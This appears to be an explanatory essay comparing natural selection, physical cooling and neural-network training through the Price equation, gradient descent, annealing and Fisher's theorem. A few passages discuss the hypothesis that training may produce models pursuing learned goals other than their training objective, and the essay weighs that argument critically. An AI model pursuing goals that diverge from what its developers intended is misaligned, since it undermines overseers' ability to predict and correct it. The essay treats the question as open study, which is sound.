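# Evolution, energy minimisation and machine learning: what the analogies say about AI systems and where they fail

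## What are the three processes, and why are they compared?

Natural selection, the cooling of a physical system and the training of a neural network all work through many small, partly random changes, and all three tend to produce order that nobody designed. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have borrowed descriptions of these processes from one another for about a century. Engineers can measure how well a model does on its training task, but they can't reliably work out from its parameters how it will act in new situations or what it will try to bring about. People working on AI safety therefore reason from cases they understand better. Evolution produced animals with goals, and a cooling metal settles into a low-energy crystal; a trained network may resemble one of these. How far that reasoning can go depends on how each process works.

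### Natural selection

Selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose a population has 100 green beetles and 900 brown ones, and offspring inherit their parents' colour. Each green beetle leaves 1.2 offspring on average and each brown beetle leaves 1. The green share rises from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent in one generation, 41 per cent after ten and 81 per cent after twenty, although no individual beetle changes colour. New variants come from mutations, which occur regardless of whether they help. In a small population, chance can outweigh a difference of this size, an effect biologists call genetic drift.

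Fitness is how much a type contributes to the next generation, relative to the other types present. If the brown beetles also left 1.2 offspring each, the population would grow faster, but the green share would stay at 10 per cent.

### A system that cools

Physicists give each possible state of a system a number, its energy, such that the system tends towards states with lower energy. Random disturbance from heat keeps the system from settling in its lowest-energy state, and temperature is the strength of that disturbance. At equilibrium, the system follows the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). At very high temperature every state is equally probable, and as the temperature approaches zero all the probability collects on the state or states of lowest energy (Hohm, 2026, *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural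 Networks*).

Between the extremes, the number of states matters as well as their energy. For example, a system with one state of energy 0 and a hundred states of energy 1 spends more than 99 per cent of its time in the low state at temperature 0.1. At temperature 1, each high state is still less probable than the low one, but there are so many that the system spends about 97 per cent of its time among them. Free energy combines energy and the number of states into one quantity, average energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures how many states the system spreads over, and for a hundred equally likely states it is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. The low state therefore has free energy 0 and the group of high states has 1 − 4.6 × temperature, so the group has lower free energy and is more probable once the temperature passes about 0.22. Water freezes for the same kind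 of reason, because below 0°C the low energy of the crystal outweighs the far greater number of arrangements open to the liquid.

This assumes that the system has time to settle, which it often doesn't. Heating a metal and then cooling it slowly, a treatment called annealing, removes defects from the crystal and so lowers the average energy per atom (Nordlund, 2002, *Simulated annealing*). If the metal cools too fast, the defects stay and the metal gets stuck in a state that has less energy than neighbouring states but not the least possible.

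### A network in training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures the network's errors on its training data, and gradient descent reduces it by repeatedly changing every parameter slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The smallest possible network has one parameter, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising w reduces the loss. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, w moves to 1.8, then 2.28, then 2.57, and the loss falls to 5.8, 2.1 and 0.7. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is 0. Real networks can have billions of parameters or more, and engineers usually train them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random sample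 of the data for each step. Because the sample changes, the direction of each step is slightly wrong in a different way.

With a second parameter, b, the output is w times the input plus b, and every pair (w, b) with 2w + b = 6 has zero loss. The pairs (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, 6) all qualify, but for an input of 10 they give 30, 14 and 6. A trained system's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data is called its generalisation. Here it depends on the learning method as well as the data. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes w twice as fast as b and ends at (2.4, 1.2), which gives 25.2. A method that tried random pairs until one fitted would generally end elsewhere. A learning method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias.

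Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm uses that score, the reward, to compute an update to the model. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950) similarly describes a reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and adds that this definition does not require the machine to have feelings. It does not require the machine to have goals either. The training objective is the loss or reward that the training process uses, while a learned goal is an outcome that the trained system's own computations steer towards. Knowing a model's training objective does not settle whether the model has a learned goal, or what that goal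 is.

### The landscape

People who compare the three processes usually draw the same picture, a point moving over hilly ground.

| | Evolution | Cooling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point on the map | one genotype, or one population's mix of genes | one state of the system | one setting of all the parameters |
| The axes | genes, or the frequencies of genes | the positions (or other variables) of the particles | one axis per parameter |
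| The height | fitness | energy | loss |
| The favoured direction | uphill | downhill | downhill |
| What shakes the point | mutation and drift | heat | the random choice of training examples |

Whether the surface runs uphill or downhill is only a convention, and the earliest drawing of this kind in biology ran downhill. Dietrich and Skipper (2012), in *A Shifting Terrain*, describe how Armand Janet, a French engineer with an interest in insects, presented a surface in 1895 on which selection pulls a species into valleys as gravity would. Hardly anyone adopted it, and the version that lasted came from the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew it independently for a congress in 1932. Wright later said he drew it because the organiser feared that biologists would not follow his equations.

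Another difference, which the first cell of the table doesn't show, is harder to dismiss. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, points out that the 1932 drawing arranges whole genotypes on a plane, although no measure of distance allows this, whereas most modern versions put gene frequencies on the axes. When the landscape maps genotypes, a point is an individual's genetic make-up and a population is a cloud of points, but when it maps gene frequencies, a point is a whole population. Wright didn't label his axes, and he knew that two dimensions were too few, since by his own conservative figures an accurate map would need about 9,000. The axes are clear for a neural network, because each parameter is a number and the loss is defined at every setting.

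The number of dimensions affects how many separate peaks a landscape is likely to have. Wright thought there would be an enormous number, and that selection would carry a species up the nearest one. He saw the central problem of evolution as how a species ever leaves that peak for a higher one. His answer was that a species could do so if it was split into small, partly isolated groups, because some of them would drift downhill by chance and come within reach of another peak. R. A. Fisher, the other leading theorist of the time, wrote to Wright that stable peaks should become rarer as dimensions are added, and expected something more like a single peak with ridges. Pigliucci argues that the picture may have kept biologists busy for decades with a problem that does not exist in the form they gave it, since a valley that blocks the way in a drawing may have a path around it in a space of thousands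 of dimensions. The same concern applies to picturing a neural network as "stuck in a valley".

A fitness landscape can also change over time. One of Wright's six panels showed a changing environment, in which, as Dietrich and Skipper put it, the peaks and valleys would rise and fall like waves on the ocean. The loss surface for a fixed set of training data does not change.

### How the ideas travelled

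In 1950, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, then trying another and keeping the better one. He compared this to evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He also noted that the analogy fails when the experimenter can trace the cause of a weakness, because they can then pick a change likely to fix it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Gradient descent does something close to this, since it computes how each parameter contributes to the error.

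In the 1960s the computer scientist John Holland invented genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones more often, mutate them, and recombine parts of different parents. *Adaptive Computation*, a memorial article on his work, traces the idea partly to his reading of Fisher. Holland's views fit poorly with the landscape picture, because he held that adaptive systems never reach a final best configuration and that a system in stable equilibrium is essentially dead.

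*Optimization by simulated annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) then borrowed from physics, treating the quantity to be minimised in a design problem as if it were the energy of a material. One test was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages of the article, sets out the procedure. The computer makes a random change to the current solution. If the change lowers the quantity, the computer keeps it. If the change raises the quantity, the computer keeps it with probability exp(−increase/temperature). It repeats this many times, lowers the temperature a little, and continues until the solution stops changing. Accepting occasional increases stops the search from getting trapped early, and the method produced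 good tours for up to 6,000 cities. The 1983 article also suggested that annealing may be a better model of natural selection than plain step-by-step improvement.

Physicists also applied their terms directly to neural networks. In a few early designs, such as Hopfield networks, the units actually settle by lowering an energy function. For networks in general, Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, compares loss to energy and the noise from random sampling in SGD to thermal noise, and lists matching terms from the two fields. Pei finds no counterpart in artificial networks for the order parameter, the quantity physicists use to tell one phase of matter from another.

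The borrowing continues. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, to adjust every parameter in language models with billions of parameters.

Arguments about the goals of AI systems borrow a conclusion from nature, whereas Turing, Holland and Kirkpatrick borrowed methods. A method that shortens the salesman's route is useful whether or not routes resemble metals. The argument from human evolution is that selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, counting its effect on relatives who carry the same genes) and produced people who often pursue other things, so training may produce models that pursue something other than their training objective. No result like a shorter route supports that inference, so it needs support from what trained models do,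 or from a reason to think that the two processes are alike in the respect that matters.

### Three claims that an analogy can make

It is easy to describe all these processes in one vocabulary. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) describes everything from the Big Bang to machine learning as flows through spaces of possible states, but explicitly disclaims predictive power across all those scales. An analogy that is supposed to predict something needs a more specific claim. The claim may be that the update rules are alike, so that both processes change in the same way from one step to the next. It may be that the end states are alike, for instance that both processes finish at a low point of some function. Or it may be that the products behave alike, so that a trained model will act in new circumstances as an evolved animal does. Evidence for one of these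 claims is not evidence for the others.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that one evolutionary update rule becomes gradient descent with added random noise as the mutations shrink. The rule adds a small random number to every parameter of a single network, then keeps or rejects the change by the same test that simulated annealing uses. The corresponding learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the size of the mutations and β is one divided by the temperature. But the scheme has no population, so nothing reproduces or competes, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more elaborate evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

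Two processes with exactly the same update rule can still reach different end states, because the end state also depends on the shape of the landscape, the starting point and the amount of noise. If their end states match only in having equally good scores, their behaviour can still differ. The two-parameter network above had zero loss at both (3, 0) and (0, 6), but its output was 30 in one case and 6 in the other.

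Something similar happens in real language models. Evolution strategies, as popularised by *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, create a few dozen copies of a model with random noise added to their parameters, score each copy, and shift the model towards the noise that scored well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that this approximates a gradient without computing one. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the method with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that does compute gradients, on a model with four billion parameters. When four tasks were trained separately, the two methods reached similar accuracy on each, with evolution strategies slightly ahead after 300 rounds. When the model learned the tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies for each, evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far from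 their starting values as GRPO did. The methods also had different side effects. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 under GRPO, while its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell 1.3 under GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues attribute the distance to noise. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the reward, so nothing corrects random steps along them, and over billions of directions those steps add up. Readers are most likely to skip the noise term in the equation that Whitelam and colleagues proved, but here it accounts for most of the movement.

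Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in smaller models. Scores under evolution strategies and GRPO were mostly within a few points of each other, though on one arithmetic task a one-billion-parameter model reached only 15.2 per cent with evolution strategies, compared with 37.6 per cent with GRPO. They followed another model through training on that task and found that an older ability declined by roughly 10 per cent under evolution strategies but held steady under GRPO. They tracked that decline on a single benchmark, so it is uncertain how general the forgetting is. The general-knowledge and instruction results from Hoy and colleagues suggest that it depends on what one tests.

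Two networks can agree on every output that anyone has checked and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares a network from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, with networks trained by SGD to draw the same picture of a skull. The pictures match, but the evolved network's internal organisation is much tidier, a difference that comparing the pictures would never have revealed. This is a toy task with a single image, and it is a conjecture that large models share the disorder of the SGD-trained networks. If they do, it could affect how they generalise.

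## How much mathematics do the three processes share?

Writing down the update rules of two processes shows whether the rules are the same. Natural selection, gradient descent and the motion of a particle jostled by heat all fit a single equation, though its terms stand for different quantities in each case. But so many other processes also fit this equation that sharing it is weak evidence that two processes are alike in other ways.

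### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published the starting point in 1970, a formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a population contains several types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value θᵢ, so the average trait is Σ qᵢθᵢ, the sum over all types. A generation later the shares are qᵢ′ and the values are θᵢ′. The change in the average is

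Δθ̄ = Σ qᵢ′θᵢ′ − Σ qᵢθᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′θᵢ splits this into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)

The first part comes from some types becoming more common, and the second from changes in the types themselves, for instance when offspring differ on average from their parents.

Now let wᵢ be the type's relative fitness, its growth divided by the population's average growth, so that qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ. The first part becomes Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ. That is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with high trait values tend to have high fitness. Writing E for an average over the original population gives the usual form:

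Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Suppose three variants have trait values 1, 2 and 3 and population shares 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and fitness is 1 + 0.1 × trait. The fitnesses are then 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with an average of 1.2. Dividing by the average gives relative fitnesses of 0.917, 1 and 1.083, and multiplying the old shares by these gives new shares of 0.229, 0.5 and 0.271. The average trait rises from 2 to about 2.042. If every offspring had a trait value 0.01 below its parent's, the second term would be −0.01 and the average would rise only to 2.032.

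The covariance between a trait and fitness equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. Here the variance is 0.5 and the slope of relative fitness is 0.0833, so the covariance is 0.042. An uphill gradient step of step size 0.5, starting at 2 on a curve with slope 0.0833, produces the same change, so the population's variance corresponds to the step size.

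The Price equation cannot be false, because its derivation only rearranges the definition of an average. If the shortest pupils leave a school class, the equation gives the exact rise in average height once those pupils are assigned fitness 0, even though nobody in the class has reproduced.

### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to many traits at once. The variance becomes a matrix M, which holds the variance of every trait and the covariance of every pair, and the slope becomes a list f with one slope per trait. Frank calls M the metric and f the force, renames the second Price term the bias b, and adds a noise term ξ that averages zero:

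Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The metric can change the direction of a step as well as its length. Suppose long legs raise fitness, arm length has no effect on it, and people with long legs tend to have long arms. If leg length has a variance of 0.5, a covariance of 0.2 with arm length and a fitness slope of 0.08, selection raises average leg length by 0.04 and average arm length by 0.016.

So far θ has been the average of a population, but an engineer usually trains one network. Frank connects the two cases by noting that the individual shares affect the update only through M, f, b and the noise. As a population narrows around its average, the slope of the best straight line approaches the ordinary gradient at that point. An algorithm with a single setting of the parameters can therefore use the same formula if it gets M from something other than a population.

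| Process | Metric (M) | Force (f) | Bias (b) | Noise (ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | variances and covariances of traits in the population | slope of relative fitness for each trait | average change from parent to offspring | genetic drift |
| Gradient descent | one step size for all parameters | downhill slope of the loss | none | none |
| SGD | one step size for all parameters | downhill slope of the loss | none | error from using a small sample |
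| Newton's method | inverse of the curvature | downhill slope of the loss | none | none |
| Adam | a step size for each parameter, smaller where recent slopes were large | downhill slope of the loss | momentum from earlier steps | error from using a small sample |
| Langevin dynamics | a step size, sometimes scaled by curvature | downhill slope of the energy or loss | none | random kicks |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. For the one-parameter network with loss (2w − 6)², the slope at w = 1 is −16 and the curvature is 8. Newton's method therefore moves w by 2 and reaches the answer, 3, in one step, where gradient descent needed many. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, keeps running averages of past slopes and of their squares. In physics, Langevin dynamics describes a particle that drifts towards low energy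 while heat pushes it around at random, so its row adds a cooling system to the table.

Frank treats the population's covariances and the inverse curvature in Newton's method as the same kind of object, a metric that lengthens a step in some directions and shortens it in others. An engineer chooses the metric or how to compute it, but in evolution it is whatever variation the population happens to have.

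### The natural gradient

The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. In the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, each type's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share times the type's fitness advantage over the average. Suppose two types both have an advantage of 0.1, but one makes up 50 per cent of the population and the other 1 per cent. Plain gradient ascent on the shares would raise both at the same rate, whereas selection raises the common type's share at a rate of 0.05 and the rare type's at 0.001.

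This is still steepest ascent if one divides each squared change by the share it starts from, so that moving a rare type by one percentage point counts as a greater distance than moving a common one. This measure, the Fisher information metric, reflects how easily one could tell the old and new populations apart from a sample. The steepest direction under it, called the natural gradient, does not depend on the variables used to describe the population. So, as *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) points out, if a bell curve describes the population well, selection also moves the centre of that curve along its natural gradient.

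Machine-learning engineers use the natural gradient too, but they apply it to a network's parameters and usually measure distance by how much the network's output probabilities change. The full metric for a network with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries, so they approximate it.

*Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) gives the result for selection on the condition that the fitnesses of the types are the slopes of a single function. This condition can fail when fitness depends on which other types are present. If three types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, their shares can cycle, whereas steepest ascent never returns to its starting point. Harper also notes that a type whose share is zero stays at zero, so the replicator equation by itself never produces a new type.

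The same formula describes Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicted the data and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the probabilities they gave the data are in the ratio 11 : 12 : 13, their new probabilities are 0.229, 0.5 and 0.271, the same numbers as for the three variants above. The shared formula does not imply that hypotheses behave like animals. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) draws this parallel and warns that well-known theorems about selection, such as Fisher's on how fast it raises average fitness, are mathematical facts that happen to model evolution.

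### When do mutation and selection follow the gradient?

Frank's law classifies the parts of an update after it has happened. Several other papers start with a mutation and selection procedure and prove that it makes the same updates as gradient descent. This is a stronger result because it may not hold when its conditions aren't met.

The proof by Whitelam and colleagues adapts a 1990s result about simulated particles to a single network that mutates under the simulated-annealing rule. They also tested the procedure on networks with 90 and 7,489 parameters that learned a sine wave. They set the temperature to zero, so the procedure rejected any change that raised the loss. The average of many mutated networks was almost identical, parameter by parameter, to the network that gradient descent produced. The match got worse as the mutations got larger.

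At a temperature above zero, single runs bore little resemblance to the path of gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still followed it. Smaller mutations do not cure this, because they slow the progress down by as much as they reduce the noise. Whitelam and colleagues infer that networks from the two methods will also generalise alike. That is right for the average network when the mutations are small enough, but at these temperatures someone who trains a single network gets one of the noisy runs. If such a run continues for long enough, the probability of finding it at any setting follows the Boltzmann distribution, with the loss in place of the energy. In this special case, evolution, training and a physical system at equilibrium really do share an update rule and an end state. (Whether ordinary SGD ends in the same way is a separate question.)

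*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a population-genetics model in which selection is strong and mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. Its algorithm tries many random changes of limited size and keeps the best. The paper proves that the change it keeps converges to the SGD step as the number of tries goes to infinity, if the surface is smooth, the gradient is not zero and the steps are very small.

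The condition of infinitely many tries becomes harder to approximate as the number of parameters grows. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. With two parameters, one direction in four lies within 45 degrees of it. With ten parameters, the figure is about one in 130, and with a hundred it is less than one in ten quadrillion. Mutation and selection can still make progress, because about half of all small enough changes reduce the loss. But in a network with a billion parameters, a typical random step that reduces the loss does so by only about a thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

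*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) gives the most ambitious derivation. It starts with a large population that reproduces asexually, in which selection multiplies the numbers of each genotype by its fitness and mutation adds a small random change with variance μ². Grimmer follows one narrow, bell-shaped cluster within this population. In each generation, selection moves the cluster's centre by the cluster's variance times the slope of the logarithm of fitness, and mutation then adds μ² to the variance. If the cluster begins as a single individual, selection does not move the centre in the first generation, because there is no variation. It moves the centre by μ² times the slope in the second generation and by 2μ² times the slope in the third.

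The cluster would otherwise become too wide for the approximation to hold, so Grimmer keeps it narrow by picking a subgroup at random and following only that subgroup. This random choice shifts the cluster's centre, and the shift is the genetic drift. The variance of the noise from this shift must equal μ² minus the change in the cluster's variance. The cluster's variance acts as the learning rate, so different choices of its size and shape yield SGD, several approximations of the natural gradient, and a stabilised form of Newton's method.

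The noise rule has odd consequences for an engineer. Lowering the learning rate requires extra noise, and the learning rate can never rise by more than μ² in one step. Adam does not fit, because its momentum carries it across flat ground, where an evolving population could move only by drift. Grimmer makes it fit by letting past slopes amplify the present slope but not replace it. The altered version still climbs a standard test surface with a narrow, curving ridge.

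Grimmer criticises both of the earlier approaches. Temperature has no counterpart in population genetics, so Whitelam and colleagues could reproduce a falling learning rate only if the environment "cooled" or the mutation rate dropped on a schedule. Frank's law can label the parts of an algorithm but does not identify the evolutionary mechanism that would produce it. Both criticisms seem fair, but Grimmer's own result holds only under narrow conditions. Reproduction must be asexual, fitness must not depend on what other types are present, and the noise must have the prescribed size, which ordinary training does not ensure. Humans reproduce sexually and compete with one another, so the proof does not cover human evolution, the example people most often cite in arguments about AI goals.

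A single training run also corresponds to a single lineage. To recover the whole population, Grimmer has to simulate many lineages and weight each by its accumulated reproductive success. Training one network leaves out the competition between lineages.

### Evolution as multilevel learning

Evolution can also be described as a kind of learning. In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021) propose seven principles for any evolving system. The first is that evolution minimises some loss function. Others are that the system's variables change at widely different speeds, that units can copy themselves, and that slow variables absorb information from fast ones and pass back instructions.

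The multilevel model treats an organism and its surroundings as one neural network. Within a single lifetime, the states of the environment and the organism change fastest, the traits that adjust to them change more slowly, and the genotype is nearly fixed. For example, when the sugar available to a bacterium changes, the bacterium can switch to using different genes within minutes or hours, but a mutation takes many generations to spread. The model is called "multilevel" because the genotype becomes the part that adjusts over thousands of generations, and the same equations apply with a different learning rate.

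The loss in this model is mainly the squared difference between the actual state of the environment and the state that the organism's network predicts. Vanchurin and colleagues equate loss with −T log(fitness), where T is a "biological temperature". This makes better prediction equivalent to greater reproductive success, but they assume the relation rather than derive it. They also assume that the slower variables follow gradient descent. The theory may be a useful way to organise biology, but it isn't evidence that evolution works like training, because it assumes this from the start.

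*Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) fills part of this gap. If the probability that a random change survives depends on loss as in a Boltzmann distribution, the average trait moves by its covariance matrix times the slope of fitness, as in the first row of the table. Biologists call this the Lande equation. The survival rule is again an assumption borrowed from physics. The paper also uses a different choice of metric to obtain an equation like Schrödinger's, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. It is hard to say what observation would count against a framework that can accommodate quantum mechanics, evolution and training algorithms.

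Supporters of the comparison don't agree on what temperature corresponds to in evolution. In *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021), the companion to the multilevel theory, temperature stands for how random evolution is. *A Test of the Thermodynamics of Evolution* (2024) notes that other work identifies it with population size. These can't be the same quantity, because chance matters less in a large population.

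### What a shared equation leaves open

Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is a way of dividing any change into parts, so no discovery about evolution or neural networks could refute it, and we learn nothing about either from the fact that both obey it. We can learn from the law only by comparing the entries in the table.

Selection and gradient descent differ most in where their information about the slope comes from. Selection relies on differences in reproduction among living individuals. In the example with three variants, it continues until everyone has trait value 3. Relative fitness still slopes upwards there, at about 0.077, but the variance is now zero, so the population stays at 3 until a mutation produces a 4. A gradient step from 3 doesn't require other variants. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the network's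 error to find the slope for every parameter at once, even if no other version of the network has ever existed.

The metric also affects which solution a process reaches. In the earlier two-parameter network, gradient descent from (w, b) = (0, 0) ended at (2.4, 1.2), which gives an output of 25.2 for an input of 10. If a population centred on (0, 0) evolves towards lower loss, and its variance in b stays four times its variance in w, it ends at (1.5, 3), and the output for the same input is 18. If b does not vary at all, the population ends at (3, 0) and the output is 30. All three processes follow Frank's law and reach zero loss, yet they generalise differently. To apply a conclusion about generalisation in evolution to training, one would have to show that the metrics are alike or that their difference doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

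Inferring goals from the equation is harder still. In Frank's law, θ can be the length of a beak or a parameter of a language model, and the law describes only how θ changes. Whether the finished system has a learned goal depends on what it computes with its parameters. A straight line fitted to points by gradient descent has no goal, even though the fitting follows the law as exactly as training a language model does.

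## Is fitness a target in the way that loss is?

An engineer usually writes the loss down before training starts and then leaves it alone. In the one-parameter network, w = 1 has a loss of 16 throughout training, whatever other networks exist. A gene variant's fitness can change during evolution, because it depends on the variant's rivals and surroundings, and selection changes both. People who compare evolution with training often write that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness as an engineer optimises a network for low loss, which leaves out this difference.

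Average relative fitness is also 1 by definition, so it cannot rise in any population. When biologists ask whether selection increases average fitness, they mean the average number of surviving offspring, which selection does increase in simple cases. Among the beetles, for example, the average rises from 1.02 towards 1.2 as green spreads. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) shows that when each type's fitness is constant, the average rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, until the fittest type has taken over. In that case, evolution resembles training on a fixed loss, except that average fitness rises while loss falls.

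### How selection can lower average fitness

Fitness is not constant when individuals affect one another. Suppose they meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The payoff is the number of offspring, and offspring behave as their parent did.

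If 90 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average and a defector gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average over everyone is 2.89. Defectors leave more offspring, so their share grows:

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
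| 5 | 31% | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Selection favours defectors in every generation, and average fitness falls until it reaches 1, the lowest value any mix of the two types can have. The population, which was nearly tripling each generation, then only replaces itself.

Average fitness can fall even when every combination of genes has a fixed fitness. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, cites a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which two genes interact. Selection depends only on how a gene's current carriers are doing, but sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm offspring who inherit it alongside different genes.

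### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) appears to rule all this out. It equates the rate of increase in average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation predicted by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. A variance can't be negative, so many biologists concluded that average fitness can't fall. When average fitness did fall in some models, many decided that the theorem was wrong.

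George Price worked out in 1972 that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher ascribed to natural selection. That part is the change that would result if gene frequencies changed but each gene's average effect on fitness stayed at its old value.

In the first generation of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators fell from 90 to 84.1 per cent. If payoffs had stayed at 2.7 for cooperators and 4.6 for defectors, this would have raised the average payoff by 0.112. That equals the variance in payoff (0.325) divided by the initial average (2.89), as the version of the theorem for separate generations requires. But everyone then met more defectors, so both payoffs dropped, which lowered the average by 0.187 and left a net fall of 0.075. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a similar case, in which selfish individuals outbreed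 their neighbours and everyone becomes worse off.

Fisher put such losses under "deterioration of the environment", where a gene's environment includes other genes. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, he judged that the evolution of other organisms probably matters more than changes in climate. He expected improvement and deterioration roughly to cancel. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, gives a model in which they cancel exactly. The best value of a trait moves at a steady rate, and the population settles at a constant distance behind it, so average fitness stays constant even though selection continues. The distance is greater if the best value moves faster, and smaller if mutation supplies more variation.

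Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's partial change to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of each parameter while holding the others constant. The comparison is apt, but gradient descent differs in that a small enough step lowers the total loss, because interactions between parameters then hardly matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff falls however slowly the population changes.

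Biologists still disagree about whether Fisher's part should be called the effect of natural selection. Grafen thinks it should, because Fisher's part captures Darwin's idea that selection is an improving process and identifies what selection improves. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, replies that selection also causes much of the change that Fisher left out. In the example, payoffs dropped because selection had made defectors more common. Frank sees no way to resolve the dispute and recommends understanding both sides. For the comparison with training, though, Birch's objection seems decisive. When engineers report that the loss went down, they mean the total change, and no theorem guarantees that selection raises average fitness overall.

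### Do organisms maximise fitness?

Individual organisms might still maximise their own fitness. In a population of defectors, an individual who switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1. Each one is doing as well as it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, even though the average payoff is at its minimum. Biologists who study behaviour rely on this kind of claim. To predict how many eggs a bird will lay, they ask how many a bird trying to maximise its fitness would lay.

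Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical basis. For a wide range of models without mutation, he proves that there is no room left for selection exactly when every organism has the best of the available phenotypes (its observable traits, including behaviour). Birch's main test case is sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies and a one in four chance of inheriting none. Selection therefore holds the variant at a stable frequency at which many people are either ill or unprotected.

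Grafen's theorem holds because his definition of equilibrium excludes this case, on the grounds that selection still favours malaria resistance. The same definition counts a population of only carriers as at equilibrium, although half their children will not be carriers. Grafen concedes that this looks evasive. A new mutation might eventually give the protection without the disease, but it would have to appear while malaria is still common. Birch concludes that fitness maximisation is a promising source of hypotheses, which biologists then have to check trait by trait.

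The two sides have since moved closer together. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept Birch's position and admit that the principle is not fully general. They describe a trade-off between two measures of fitness. The number of an organism's offspring predicts the spread of genes in more situations, but it depends partly on help from others, which the organism can't control. Inclusive fitness leaves out the help an organism receives and adds the help it gives, weighted by relatedness, so it depends on the organism's own behaviour. But inclusive fitness is hard to define when effects don't add up. For example, if two hunters together catch more than twice what one would alone, it is unclear how much of the extra food to credit to each.

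In *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, Birch (2019) distinguishes fitness as a predictor of genetic change from fitness as a standard for judging whether a trait has improved. A training loss usually serves both purposes, since the algorithm computes its updates from the same number that the engineer monitors.

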